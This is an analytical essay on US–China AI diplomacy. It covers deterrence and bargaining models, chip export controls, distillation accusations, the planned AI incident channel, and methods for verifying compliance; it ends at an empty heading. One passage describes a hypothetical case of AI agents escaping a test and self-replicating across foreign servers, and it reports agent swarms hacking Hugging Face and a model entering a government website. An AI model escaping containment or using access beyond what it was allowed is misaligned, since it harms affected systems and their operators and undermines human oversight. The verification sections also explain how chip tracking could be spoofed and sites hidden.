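Facts about strength can be equally hard to communicate. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at 50%. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved, but it could not prove this to Russia without revealing how it planned to win. An AI laboratory or defence ministry is in a similar position if the only convincing proof of what its systems can or cannot do would also help a rival copy or defeat them.

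A state can make its assurances more believable by taking a step that would harm it if the other side exploited it. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, showed that such signals work only if trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. A speech about human control carries no such risk. A rival might learn more from an offer to let foreign inspectors into a large data centre, because a government that planned a secret training run there would be reluctant to make it.

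Yoder and Haynes (2020) describe the academic dispute about how far distrust can block agreement. Offensive realists, who expect great powers to compete for dominance, argue that states have to assume the worst about each other. Their critics think peaceful states should always be able to find a signal that involves enough sacrifice to be convincing but is still safe enough to send. With AI, few signals may meet both conditions. If a government believes that pausing for a few months could lose it a lasting lead, it will see any convincing signal as too dangerous to send.

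Some historical evidence supports the view that distrust alone can prevent a deal. *Trust and Missed Opportunities in International Relations*, a study of the Cold War, argues that states often fail to cooperate even when their preferences are compatible. But *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* calls the two games usually inadequate as models of international conflict. They reduce a conflict to four outcomes and leave out how governments negotiate over terms, change their minds and argue internally.

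### Promises that a stronger state need not keep

Fearon also described a problem that better information cannot solve. Two states may understand each other's motives perfectly and still fail to make a deal, because one of them will later have both the power and a reason to break it. A state that is about to become much stronger can promise to be generous afterwards, but nothing will hold it to that promise. In Fearon's account, the declining state may then attack first, less because it fears a later attack than because it fears the peace it would have to accept once it is weaker.

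Suppose, in his model, that two states dispute something worth 1 a year, and both value each year at 90% of the one before, so the total is worth 10. The rising state has a 50% chance of winning a war now and a 90% chance from next year. If the declining state fights now, it gets 5 on average, minus its losses from fighting. If it waits, it could end up with only 1, even if the rising state gives up everything for the first year, because the rising state could then demand everything from the second year on. The declining state therefore prefers war now unless its losses from fighting would exceed 4.

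Powell (2006) found that large, rapid shifts in power cause several kinds of bargaining failure that Fearon had treated separately. Advanced AI could cause such a shift, and the essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that there is a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state builds superintelligence. Nuclear war would be too destructive to be worth fighting over almost any stake, so nuclear powers may instead use sabotage or cyberattacks against each other.

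An American or Chinese promise to share the benefits of superintelligence with the other two powers would have this weakness. Leaders also cannot bind their successors, as Jervis noted. The Trump administration revoked Joe Biden's 2023 order on reporting large training runs and later rescinded his worldwide licensing rule for AI chips. Foreign governments have reason to ask how long any American commitment would last.

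### A closer race can be less safe

So far each state has had only two choices, but a developer can also race with more or less care. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled this choice in *Racing to the Precipice*. Each team has a random capability between 0 and some maximum, and picks a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The chance that this AI works as intended equals the winner's safety level. If it fails, everyone suffers a disaster.

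Unlike a single planner, the teams also mind losing, and the model represents how much they mind as enmity. At an enmity of 0, a team does not care who succeeds, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone.

With the maximum capability set at 1, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

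| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 3 teams, enmity 1 | 67% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 3 teams, enmity 0.5 | 33% | 63% | 53% |

A third team raises the risk in every column, and less enmity lowers it. The surprising result is that knowledge about capabilities makes matters worse. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to cut precautions. When everyone's capability is public, the leader cuts precautions if the second team is close behind. In that case:

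leader's safety level = lead ÷ enmity, up to a maximum of 1

This complicates the argument for openness, because a government that learns how close its rival has come may take more risks. But the model is about knowing a rival's capabilities, while an agreement mainly requires knowing whether the rival complies. In practice, inspectors would probably learn something about both. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust an agreement needs.

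The model may also help explain why export controls are so hard to judge. They may lengthen the American lead, giving American developers more room for safety, but they also increase enmity. If the lead grew from 0.2 to 0.3 while enmity rose from 0.5 to 1, the leader's safety level would fall from 0.4 to 0.3. Nobody knows the real values, and Russia is not an equal third team in frontier models.

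### American chip controls

On 16 November 2026, as Trump set off for the summit in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department issued its latest controls, a rule on remote access to advanced chips. The rule requires licences for five countries, including Singapore and Brazil. *China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026) reports that data centres anywhere in the world will also need an American licence to supply large amounts of advanced computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or any country under a US arms embargo, such as Russia. Before the rule, a Chinese company that could not buy the best Nvidia chips could often rent time on them abroad.

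The US Commerce Department said its chip rule was meant to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions. The rule exempts systems that online retailers and social media companies use, because the department does not consider them the same security threat. China's foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion" and said it went against the two countries' common understandings, according to Deccan Chronicle's *China Condemns US Chip Curbs on Five Nations Ahead of Trump Visit* (2026). The ministry also threatened countermeasures.

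Both reactions can be sincere. Jervis calls it a security dilemma when the steps a state takes to protect itself make others less safe. The dilemma gets worse when leaders fail to see it. In 1949 Secretary of State Dean Acheson told the Senate that only a country planning aggression had reason to fear the NATO treaty. On that view, a Soviet objection could only be evidence of bad intentions. American officials who regard chip controls as purely defensive may interpret Chinese protests the same way, as evidence of bad intentions.

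Governments can also make the opposite mistake. Jervis recalls that British leaders in the 1930s, who had learned to worry about needless spirals of hostility, treated Hitler as a man with limited and legitimate grievances. A government cannot avoid the security dilemma simply by assuming that its rival is acting out of fear.

The history of the controls gives each side further grounds for suspicion. According to a Reuters report in the Korea Times, *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), the Commerce Department announced in early 2025 that it would not enforce Biden's licensing rule. The department did not replace the rule until November 2026. In the meantime, restricted Nvidia chips worth billions of dollars went to data centres used by Chinese AI companies. Washington sees this as evidence that Chinese companies will exploit any gap in the rules.

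Chinese officials have no reliable way of telling whether the new rule's controls are a bargaining tool or are meant to keep China behind permanently. The rule's authorship and timing make its purpose unclear. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it, and Treasury Secretary Bessent also announced the US–China AI dialogue in September. Reuters reports that Trump often threatens or takes action on technology before meetings with Beijing. China might get the controls lifted in exchange for something if they are a bargaining tool, but not if they are meant to keep it behind.

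### Distillation and espionage

Washington's main recent complaint concerns distillation, the training of one AI model on the outputs of another. A developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers, so it does not need to steal the stronger model. Lawfare describes this as a cheap way to improve a less capable model. Developers also use distillation legitimately, for instance to make smaller versions of their own systems. The US agencies that complained about it acknowledge that it is a useful research technique, according to Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*.

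On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) lists six: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies said the companies had extracted billions of tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write, since 2024. They said the companies sent requests by several routes to get access they were not entitled to, and shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers.

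The agencies added that this was "likely with Chinese government awareness". They also described distillation as a critical part of China's industrial policy, according to CyberScoop. ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry rejected the accusations. Its spokesperson Mao Ning told the United States to refrain from "unfounded accusations or smears" and attributed China's progress to self-reliance.

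The evidence for large-scale copying is fairly strong. Anthropic reported 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and a company can see such traffic on its own systems. But American AI companies compete with the accused firms and benefit from restrictions on them. The claim about the Chinese government is weaker, since being "likely" aware of the copying is less than directing or approving it. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, quotes an analyst who says that such beliefs shape American policy "whether fully substantiated or not".

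None of the six companies broke an arms-control agreement. But if American officials think Beijing tolerates the copying of models, they will probably expect it to tolerate breaches of an AI treaty too, which lowers p in the worked example.

On the day the agencies published the accusation, Bessent said that the Chinese "distill our models and they can never get ahead of us". If he is right, slower American development would also slow China, so the United States would risk less by holding back. But his claim is hard to reconcile with his warnings, made the same year, that China might pull ahead.

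Ordinary espionage adds to the distrust. In 2024 US prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with stealing AI secrets (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). In August 2026 the American Hospital Association passed on to hospitals a US government warning that a China-linked group, QTFY, hacks military targets and critical infrastructure (*Joint Cybersecurity Advisory*, 2026). China's Ministry of State Security, in turn, accused the NSA in October 2025 of hacking the centre that keeps China's official time.

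Spying can also reassure, because a government that secretly confirms its rival is holding back has less reason to race. But the government can rarely publish what it found, and the same intrusion could be used to prepare an attack.

### Secret programmes and the Soviet breach of the Biological Weapons Convention

Armed forces hide much of their work on AI, and CSET notes that they tend to assume the worst about each other. Civilian and military AI are also hard to tell apart, because the same data centre can be used to train a chatbot or a system for selecting targets. Even a government that kept its military programme within agreed limits would have trouble proving that it had.

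The Soviet biological weapons programme is the standard example of what a rival might be hiding. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons but has no system of inspections. Its three sponsors were the Soviet Union, the United States and Britain.

Soon after signing, the Soviet leadership secretly expanded its programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network of institutes that looked like a civilian pharmaceutical organisation. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people, who worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox.

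In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States raised its suspicions the following year but could not prove them, and some Western scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible. Firm evidence of the Soviet biological weapons programme came only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

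Washington had suspected cheating for about a decade but could not prove it, partly because the same laboratories and fermenters can make vaccines or weapons. An accident might have exposed the programme, but outsiders could not rule out an innocent explanation.

Distrust also helped to sustain the cheating. The United States had ended its offensive programme in 1969, but Soviet officials did not trust the announcement. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* that he had believed the United States was running a secret programme until he visited American sites in 1991. The case partly fits the assurance game, although the Soviet military may have wanted the weapons anyway.

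The largest AI training runs need far more visible buildings and electricity than a laboratory does, but improvements to algorithms and the military use of finished models leave much less for outsiders to see.

### How rivals have cooperated without trust

The Cold War rivals reached some agreements despite their distrust. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each side could detect explosions from outside the other's territory. They left out underground tests because they could not agree on inspections. The first US–Soviet agreement on strategic weapons, in 1972, counted missile silos and submarines that satellites could see, and both sides promised not to interfere with those satellites.

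The negotiators designed the agreements around what they could check. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, stresses that reciprocity works only if states can tell cooperation from cheating and expect to deal with each other again. Jervis adds that an agreement is easiest to keep if a single betrayal does little harm but a breakdown of cooperation would do everyone serious harm. He therefore recommends splitting a large bargain into many small ones, so that each side can see whether the other has complied before risking more.

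Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, makes a similar argument about the proposed warning line for AI incidents. He thinks it requires both countries to admit they are vulnerable, but doesn't require prior strategic trust (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). Neither government would have to give up a model or a chip to take part.

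Limits on development would be harder to build up in this way. Fearon compares some conflicts to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight, but who would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Dealing with each other repeatedly doesn't help, because the victim of the first betrayal can't retaliate. If a lead in AI can bring permanent dominance, a government that holds back while its rival cheats may be in the same position. But if countries that fall behind can catch up within months, as Chinese developers have so far, that government could end its own restraint after a breach and recover most of what it had lost.

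## Lines of communication between Washington and Beijing

Talking requires less trust than any other step the United States and China could take on AI, and either government can withdraw if the other abuses the arrangement. The two countries have held official talks on AI since 2024, which by early December 2026 had produced a shared statement on nuclear weapons, a dialogue, and an agreement to set up a channel for AI incidents.

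### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to hold government talks on AI when they met in California in November 2023. Their officials met for one day in Geneva, on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council, who later testified for Anthropic on chip controls, led the American delegation with Seth Center of the State Department. Yang Tao, who ran the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America, led the Chinese delegation.

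The Americans raised the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese delegation objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry and wanted the United Nations to be the main forum for AI governance. Neither side intended to change the policy the other complained about most. The governments published separate accounts instead of a joint statement and held no second round while Biden was in office.

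In Lima on 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included the point in their published accounts. Neither was known to be planning to let a machine decide on a launch, so they gave up little by agreeing. The statement was not a treaty and did not provide for inspections. It also covered only the final decision. If an AI system misread radar data and reported incoming missiles, a president might have minutes to respond, but a human would still formally be making the decision, as the statement requires.

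### Beijing in May, New York in September

AI came up again when Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. According to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed to hold intergovernmental talks on AI. Lim and Kok write that the leaders discussed the idea but did not formalise it. Both accounts can be true if Trump and Xi agreed in principle and left the arrangements to officials.

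Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer discussed the matter with Vice-Premier He Lifeng and the trade negotiator Li Chenggang at JPMorgan's headquarters in New York on 20 September. Bessent proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that Bessent presented this as a channel for communication rather than anything like a treaty. Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted. The Chinese account, carried in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), contained one sentence on AI and omitted the American proposal.

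All four were economic officials, whereas diplomats and security officials had led the talks in 2024. The economic teams are senior and meet often, so AI gets regular attention. But a tariff dispute could now interrupt the AI talks, and a finance ministry is unlikely to be the first to hear about a runaway cyberattack. Greer also kept chip controls off the agenda, although Stanciuc describes them as the issue Beijing has most consistently wanted to reopen.

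### The American and Chinese texts of September 2026

Trump and Xi approved the dialogue and the channel in Washington later that week, and each government then published its own list of results. *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (The Korea Times, 2026) quotes the American wording. The Chinese wording is from *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026).

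| Point | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the forum | US–China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China–US AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agree to establish it |
| Purpose | Exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | Exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
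| Incident channel | Agreed, for "SI incidents" | Agreed, for "AI incidents" |
| Terminology | Both leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | No such item |

On AI, the two governments agreed only to a dialogue for exchanging views and a channel for incidents. Neither text limits what anyone may build or test. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what kind of notice each side would give.

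The largest difference is over the name. Chinese officials and state media have mostly kept saying "AI". When Bessent spoke about the "SI" (super intelligence) dialogue in November, *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China* (Shi and Liu, 2026) called it a dialogue on "artificial intelligence". Perhaps Xi accepted Trump's term in conversation and his ministry ignored it, or perhaps the White House made too much of a polite reply. In a crisis, an official who took "super intelligence" literally might decide that the channel did not cover a fault in an ordinary drone program.

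The other differences matter less. "By November" would have allowed an October meeting, and "next exchange" implies that both governments counted the New York talks, or some earlier contact, as the first.

The Chinese list also includes a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention, separate from the AI channel, that the two armed forces will conclude "as soon as possible". ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) quotes Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, who sees such mechanisms as an attempt to make stability depend less on the two presidents' personal relationship.

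American and Chinese officials have since described different aims for the dialogue. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, wrote that it must not "drift toward global governance". A month later, Foreign Minister Wang Yi said that the two countries should discuss "globally applicable rules and standards", according to *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts...* (Xinhua, 2026). An incident channel can work without settling this disagreement. But if the dialogue moves on to testing standards, the disagreement will come up fairly soon, because a standard shared by the two leading AI powers would affect everyone else.

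### What Bessent expects from the dialogue

The fullest public description of the plan is still Bessent's speech of 10 November to the National Committee on US–China Relations in New York. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* reports that he expected the two sides to exchange testing methods and best practices for keeping human judgment in command, and to take on more areas of risk management as the technology advanced.

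Neither September text mentioned testing. Shi and Liu's account of the speech mentions shared risks and misunderstandings but not testing. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that China's public summary did not list the work areas Bessent described. For now, the United States expects an exchange of testing methods, but China has not publicly endorsed one in the same terms. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, told EconoTimes that cooperation might begin with non-sensitive technical information, though distrust could hinder even that.

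American officials have also described the channel's scope in three ways. In New York, Bessent spoke of incidents that could threaten national security. The White House list refers only to "SI incidents". In the November speech, each government would warn the other of serious incidents involving its own models. This last version leaves a gap for open-weight models. If criminals in a third country used a downloaded Chinese model to attack an American power company, the Chinese developer might know nothing about it, and Beijing could reasonably say the model was no longer under Chinese control.

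### Shenzhen and the claim about military decisions

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, during the APEC summit in Shenzhen, where there was also talk of a three-way meeting with Vladimir Putin. Trump then told NBC that he and Xi both favoured at least "minimum guardrails" for AI but had not discussed what "minimum" meant (quoted in BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). Without a definition, the agreement commits neither side to much.

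A day later, back in the United States, Bessent made a more specific claim. In an interview with the business channel CNBC he listed an agreement on military AI among the main achievements of the trip. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes three versions of what the presidents had agreed:

- humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes";
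- SI should not be autonomous "for major military actions";
- no "major military operation" should begin without a human being involved.

The first version would cover a drone choosing a single target, but the other two might not, because a single drone strike is not a major operation. Armed forces are much more likely to use AI for small, fast decisions than for launching a war, so it matters a great deal which version the presidents meant.

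In its account of the Shenzhen meeting, the Chinese foreign ministry recorded Xi's call to keep AI under human control, but reports of that account describe no agreement on military decisions. Xi's call is compatible with Bessent's claim but does not confirm it. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) says the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for a "relationship of strategic stability", which could include military AI. The evidence for the agreement is therefore one American participant's description in a television interview.

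In 2024, by contrast, both governments published similarly worded statements requiring human *control* over the use of nuclear weapons. Bessent spoke of human *involvement*, which is a weaker condition. An officer who approves a computer's list of eighty targets in a minute is involved in the decision but has little control over it. If Bessent's account is accurate, the two countries have extended the principle to many more weapons but perhaps weakened it.

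### Whether the November dialogue met

Whether the next exchange in the dialogue has taken place depends on what counts as a meeting. The Korea Times wrote that the "next exchange" probably meant the summit in Shenzhen, and Bessent said beforehand that the summit would advance the dialogue. If the summit counts, the exchange took place on 19 November at the highest possible level, and its known results are Trump's undefined guardrails and the military understanding that Bessent described.

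There is no public record of a separate working session of officials in November. EconoTimes reported on 17 November that the governments had not announced a date for one, and neither appears to have published a date, a list of participants or a result since then. There is also no public announcement that the incident channel has opened. On 10 November, Bessent said the two countries were still setting it up. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they could clarify both points.

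### One alert, step by step

Suppose that engineers at an American AI company discover that some of its agents have escaped from a test and are copying themselves onto servers around the world, including some in Chinese ports and hospitals. Such an incident is plausible. Lim and Kok note that in July 2026 a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The table shows how a warning about this hypothetical incident would travel through the planned channel.

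| Step | What happens in the example | What the public texts leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The company notices unusual traffic and traces it to its own agents | Whether companies must look for such incidents |
| Report to government | The company calls an agency in Washington | Whether it has to report, to whom, and how quickly |
| Decision to warn | Officials judge whether the incident is serious enough | The threshold, and who decides |
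| Message | Washington tells Beijing which systems are affected and that nobody ordered an attack | Who staffs the channel, in which language, and what a warning must contain |
| Reply | Beijing confirms receipt and asks how to recognise the agents | Whether Beijing has to answer, and by when |
| Joint action | Both countries block the agents and share what they learn | Whether either side has to act, and whether companies may talk to each other directly |

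The public texts do not cover any of these steps. The governments may have settled some of these questions in private, and they could have good reasons for not publishing a threshold, since an attacker might try to stay just below it. But companies can hardly follow a procedure they don't know about. Manoj Harjani, a researcher at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that private-sector involvement was a key missing element. Stanciuc cites a Nikkei report that American negotiators had intended to ask laboratories in both countries to share information about threats, but neither government's list of results includes such an arrangement.

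A smaller incident shows how difficult it is to set the threshold for a warning. OpenAI disclosed that during an internal exercise in June 2026, one of its models had entered non-public parts of an Australian government website for Medicare statistics. The company found no evidence that the model had accessed individual patients' records. If the website had been Chinese, American officials might well have decided that the intrusion didn't threaten national security and sent no warning. But Chinese investigators would have found an American AI system inside a government health computer and had no innocent explanation for it.

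Christopher LaRoche argued in a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article, summarised by EconoTimes, that the United States and China have no shared criteria for when to notify each other of an incident and no common understanding of how to respond, so one could mistake a technical fault for an attack. A notification threshold based on damage would miss many of these cases. Taking into account whether the other side was likely to notice the incident, and what it would probably conclude, would catch more of them but produce many more messages.

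### Calls that nobody answered

Even a well-designed channel is of little use if no one answers. The United States and China agreed on a direct line between their presidents in 1998. In May 1999, during NATO's war against Yugoslavia, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people, which Washington called an accident. American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts, and Bill Clinton and Jiang Zemin did not speak until a week later.

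In April 2001 a US surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the American crew made an emergency landing on the island. For about twelve hours the US ambassador, Joseph Prueher, could not get a senior Chinese official to talk to him. The two defence ministries agreed on a telephone link in 2008. In 2021 Kurt Campbell, Biden's chief adviser on the Indo-Pacific, complained that the hotlines rang in empty rooms. The defence link did not help in February 2023, when China's defence minister declined to take his American counterpart's call after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed US territory.

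A twelve-hour delay could do much more damage in the hypothetical AI incident. If the number of infected computers doubled every two hours, 1,000 would become 64,000 in that time.

Beijing's silence has several possible explanations. Chinese officials below the top often cannot speak before the leadership has settled on a position. Refusing a call also lets Beijing show its anger without doing anything more dangerous. Some Chinese strategists think crisis hotlines encourage American forces to take more risks near China's coast, and compare them to seat belts for a speeding driver. Better equipment would solve none of these problems. An agreed duty to confirm receipt within an hour, even without a substantive reply, might help when officials are still waiting for the leadership's position.

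Communication between the two countries has sometimes worked. In October 2020 General Mark Milley, the highest-ranking US military officer, saw intelligence suggesting that Chinese leaders feared an American attack. He called his counterpart, General Li Zuocheng, to say that none was coming, and called again in January 2021 after the riot at the US Capitol. Li took both calls. He and Milley already knew each other, and China had no recent grievance that would have made talking awkward.

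### Whether a crisis channel needs trust

Sun Chenghao, the Tsinghua researcher, thinks the alert system can rest on shared vulnerability without prior trust. He expects that designated contacts, an agreed way of classifying incidents and emergency procedures will help each government find out early in a crisis what has happened and what the other intends. He says this matters most when the danger is miscalculation.

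Rival powers can use a direct line of communication even when they distrust each other, as the United States and the Soviet Union did during the Cold War. They set up their hotline in 1963, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis. During the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967, Lyndon Johnson used it to tell Soviet leaders that American aircraft were flying towards a damaged US ship and had no other purpose. The Soviet Union could have mistaken those flights for an intervention in the war.

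A simple model shows what Sun's argument depends on. A government should send a warning if:

q × B > D

Here q is the chance that the other side answers and uses the warning well. B is the harm the sender would then avoid, and D is what the sender loses by revealing the problem, for example embarrassment or details of a weakness that a rival could exploit. With some invented numbers:

| Situation | B | D | Chance of a useful answer needed |
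|---|---|---|---|
| The incident threatens both countries | 10 | 3 | More than 30% |
| It threatens both, but the warning reveals a serious weakness | 10 | 8 | More than 80% |
| It threatens mainly the other country | 2 | 3 | No chance is high enough |

In the first case, Sun is right. A government that expects its rival to ignore most warnings should still send this one, because it needs help to protect itself. Trust matters more in the second case, where the sender has to worry about what the rival will do with the information. In the third case, a government that thinks only of the incident would stay silent. A government might still send a warning if it feared retaliation, which would raise B, or if it wanted to receive such warnings in future.

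The receiver also needs some trust, because a government that had deliberately launched a cyberattack could use the channel to call it an accident. Beijing would have more reason to believe the American warning in the example if it included something Chinese engineers could check at once, such as the agents' network addresses or a working method for shutting them down. An attacker would be reluctant to share this information.

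The earlier failures also suggest a limit to Sun's argument. In 1999, 2001 and 2023, China saw itself as the injured party, and silence was part of its protest. It would probably see itself that way again if American AI agents spread through Chinese hospitals. It would have a stronger reason to answer than in 1999, because the damage would still be growing and Washington would have information that could stop it. It is hard to predict whether this would outweigh its anger.

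George Chen of The Asia Group, an American consultancy, is more cautious about the talks as a whole. He told Lim and Kok that the talks would become substantive only after the two sides had built mutual trust, and that sensitive subjects such as AI weapons and distillation could wait for later meetings. He and Sun are mostly describing different steps, since officials can exchange phone numbers without much trust but would need more to discuss how their armed forces use AI. Harjani thinks both countries could easily set up an alert system, but he doubts that they will use it effectively and expects it to change little about their competition.

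Regular tests of the AI channel could ease some of the doubt about whether the other side would answer. Operators on the Washington–Moscow hotline exchanged test messages every hour, so either side would have noticed quickly if the other had stopped answering. Similar tests between Washington and Beijing would require no agreement on thresholds and would reveal no secrets.

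## Checking compliance without trusting the other side

A promise about AI development needs verification, meaning technical or human ways to check that a state is keeping it. An hourly test message shows that somebody is staffing a government's hotline, but not what that government's laboratories are training.

Some agreements are much easier to check than others. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) rates several kinds of agreement under deliberately difficult assumptions: developers can spread training over many sites, algorithms improve quickly, and armies and intelligence agencies are among the users.

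| Agreement | Can states verify it today? | After five years of serious work? |
|---|---|---|
| Pooling resources for a shared project | Yes | Yes |
| Sharing AI chips or knowledge of AI risks | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | The same |
| Detecting AI emergencies and responding to them | No | Maybe |
| Rules on what data centres compute | No | Yes |
| Rules on AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

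A cap on training runs limits what data centres compute, so on this rating nobody could verify it properly yet. Rules on weapons, where Russia's participation matters most, would still be hard to check after five years of work.

Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about the near future, because inspectors with enough physical access can often make up for missing technology. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that most treaty proposals rely on chips that meter their own use and on cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model, and that neither yet meets the standard governments would need. An agreement signed soon would therefore need more intrusive inspections than one signed in five years.

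### What each method can show

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) at the American research organisation RAND, divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors have to check that the computing a state declares is what it claims to be, and that the state has no undeclared large-scale computing. The paper covers activities that occupy thousands of advanced chips for months. The table below combines its findings with those of Scher and Thiergart and those in *How to Catch a GPU* by Koopmanschap and Barten (2026).

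| Method | What it shows | What it misses | Secrets it exposes | Available today? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking chips from the factory | How many new chips there are and who has them | Older chips, and theft or smuggling on the way | Production figures and customers | Mostly; a register would take less than a year |
| Counting chips on site | Whether declared chips are where their owner says | Undeclared sites, and what the chips compute | The site's equipment and security systems | Yes |
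| Satellite images and power records | Large data centres | Small or disguised ones, and what any site computes | Few; power records need the host country's help | Yes |
| Devices on or next to chips | What kind of work the chips do, and how much | Chips without a device, and clever tampering | Possibly models and code, if the device leaks | Not at the necessary level of security |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Potentially any breach | Small, loyal teams | Whatever the person knows | Yes, but nobody knows how well they would work |

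### Counting chips

Each government would first declare its AI data centres and the chips in them. Inspectors would then visit, compare the chips' identifiers with the declaration, and install cameras to show whether anyone moves the hardware. They would only need to check a random sample of the declared chips. If 1% were missing, a sample of 300 would include at least one missing chip about 95% of the time.

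New chips are fairly easy to track. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 factories that make advanced AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten note that only three companies make the special memory these chips need, and they think a secret factory for advanced AI chips is infeasible today and will probably remain so for some years.

Chips already in use are harder to trace. Epoch AI has estimated that there are 20.2 million advanced AI chips in the world and has traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. Another 1.1 million are somewhere in China, and 3.4 million belong to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace most of the remainder, but that about a million chips would still be unaccounted for, enough for a hundred hidden clusters of 10,000 chips each. Chips smuggled into China or Russia are especially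 likely to be missing from any register based on sales records.

Chips could also report their location. A chip would answer signals from servers in known places, and the delay would show roughly how far away it was. Each chip would prove its identity with a secret digital key. If a government extracted the key, another device could impersonate the chip while the real one was used elsewhere. Scher and Thiergart doubt that present chips could withstand such an attack by a major power, and expect secure versions to take at least two years.

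### Looking for hidden data centres

A data centre with 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts of power and has to remove as much heat. It therefore usually has large cooling towers or chillers next to a rather small building, an unusual combination. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks like that of a hospital or hotel. A hundred chips fit into a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

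Koopmanschap and Barten base the 10-megawatt limit largely on one test, in which a computer program examining satellite images recognised every AI data centre above that size and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies can probably do better than a program working from public images, but no one was trying to hide the sites in this test. Koopmanschap and Barten would not rule out a hidden cluster of 10,000 chips, or even 100,000, in a state that disguises its sites, although the larger one would be difficult to conceal.

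Electricity records have a similar weakness. An AI data centre uses a lot of power at a steady rate all day, but so do smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. Most of the several hundred data centres above 10 megawatts do little AI work. A government could also power a secret site from a source outside the public grid. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a naval reactor, which can produce tens of megawatts.

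If governments tracked all new chips reliably, they would have to make this search only once, when the agreement began. If the tracking missed some chips, they would have to keep searching, and the sites would get smaller as chips improved.

### Finding out what declared chips are doing

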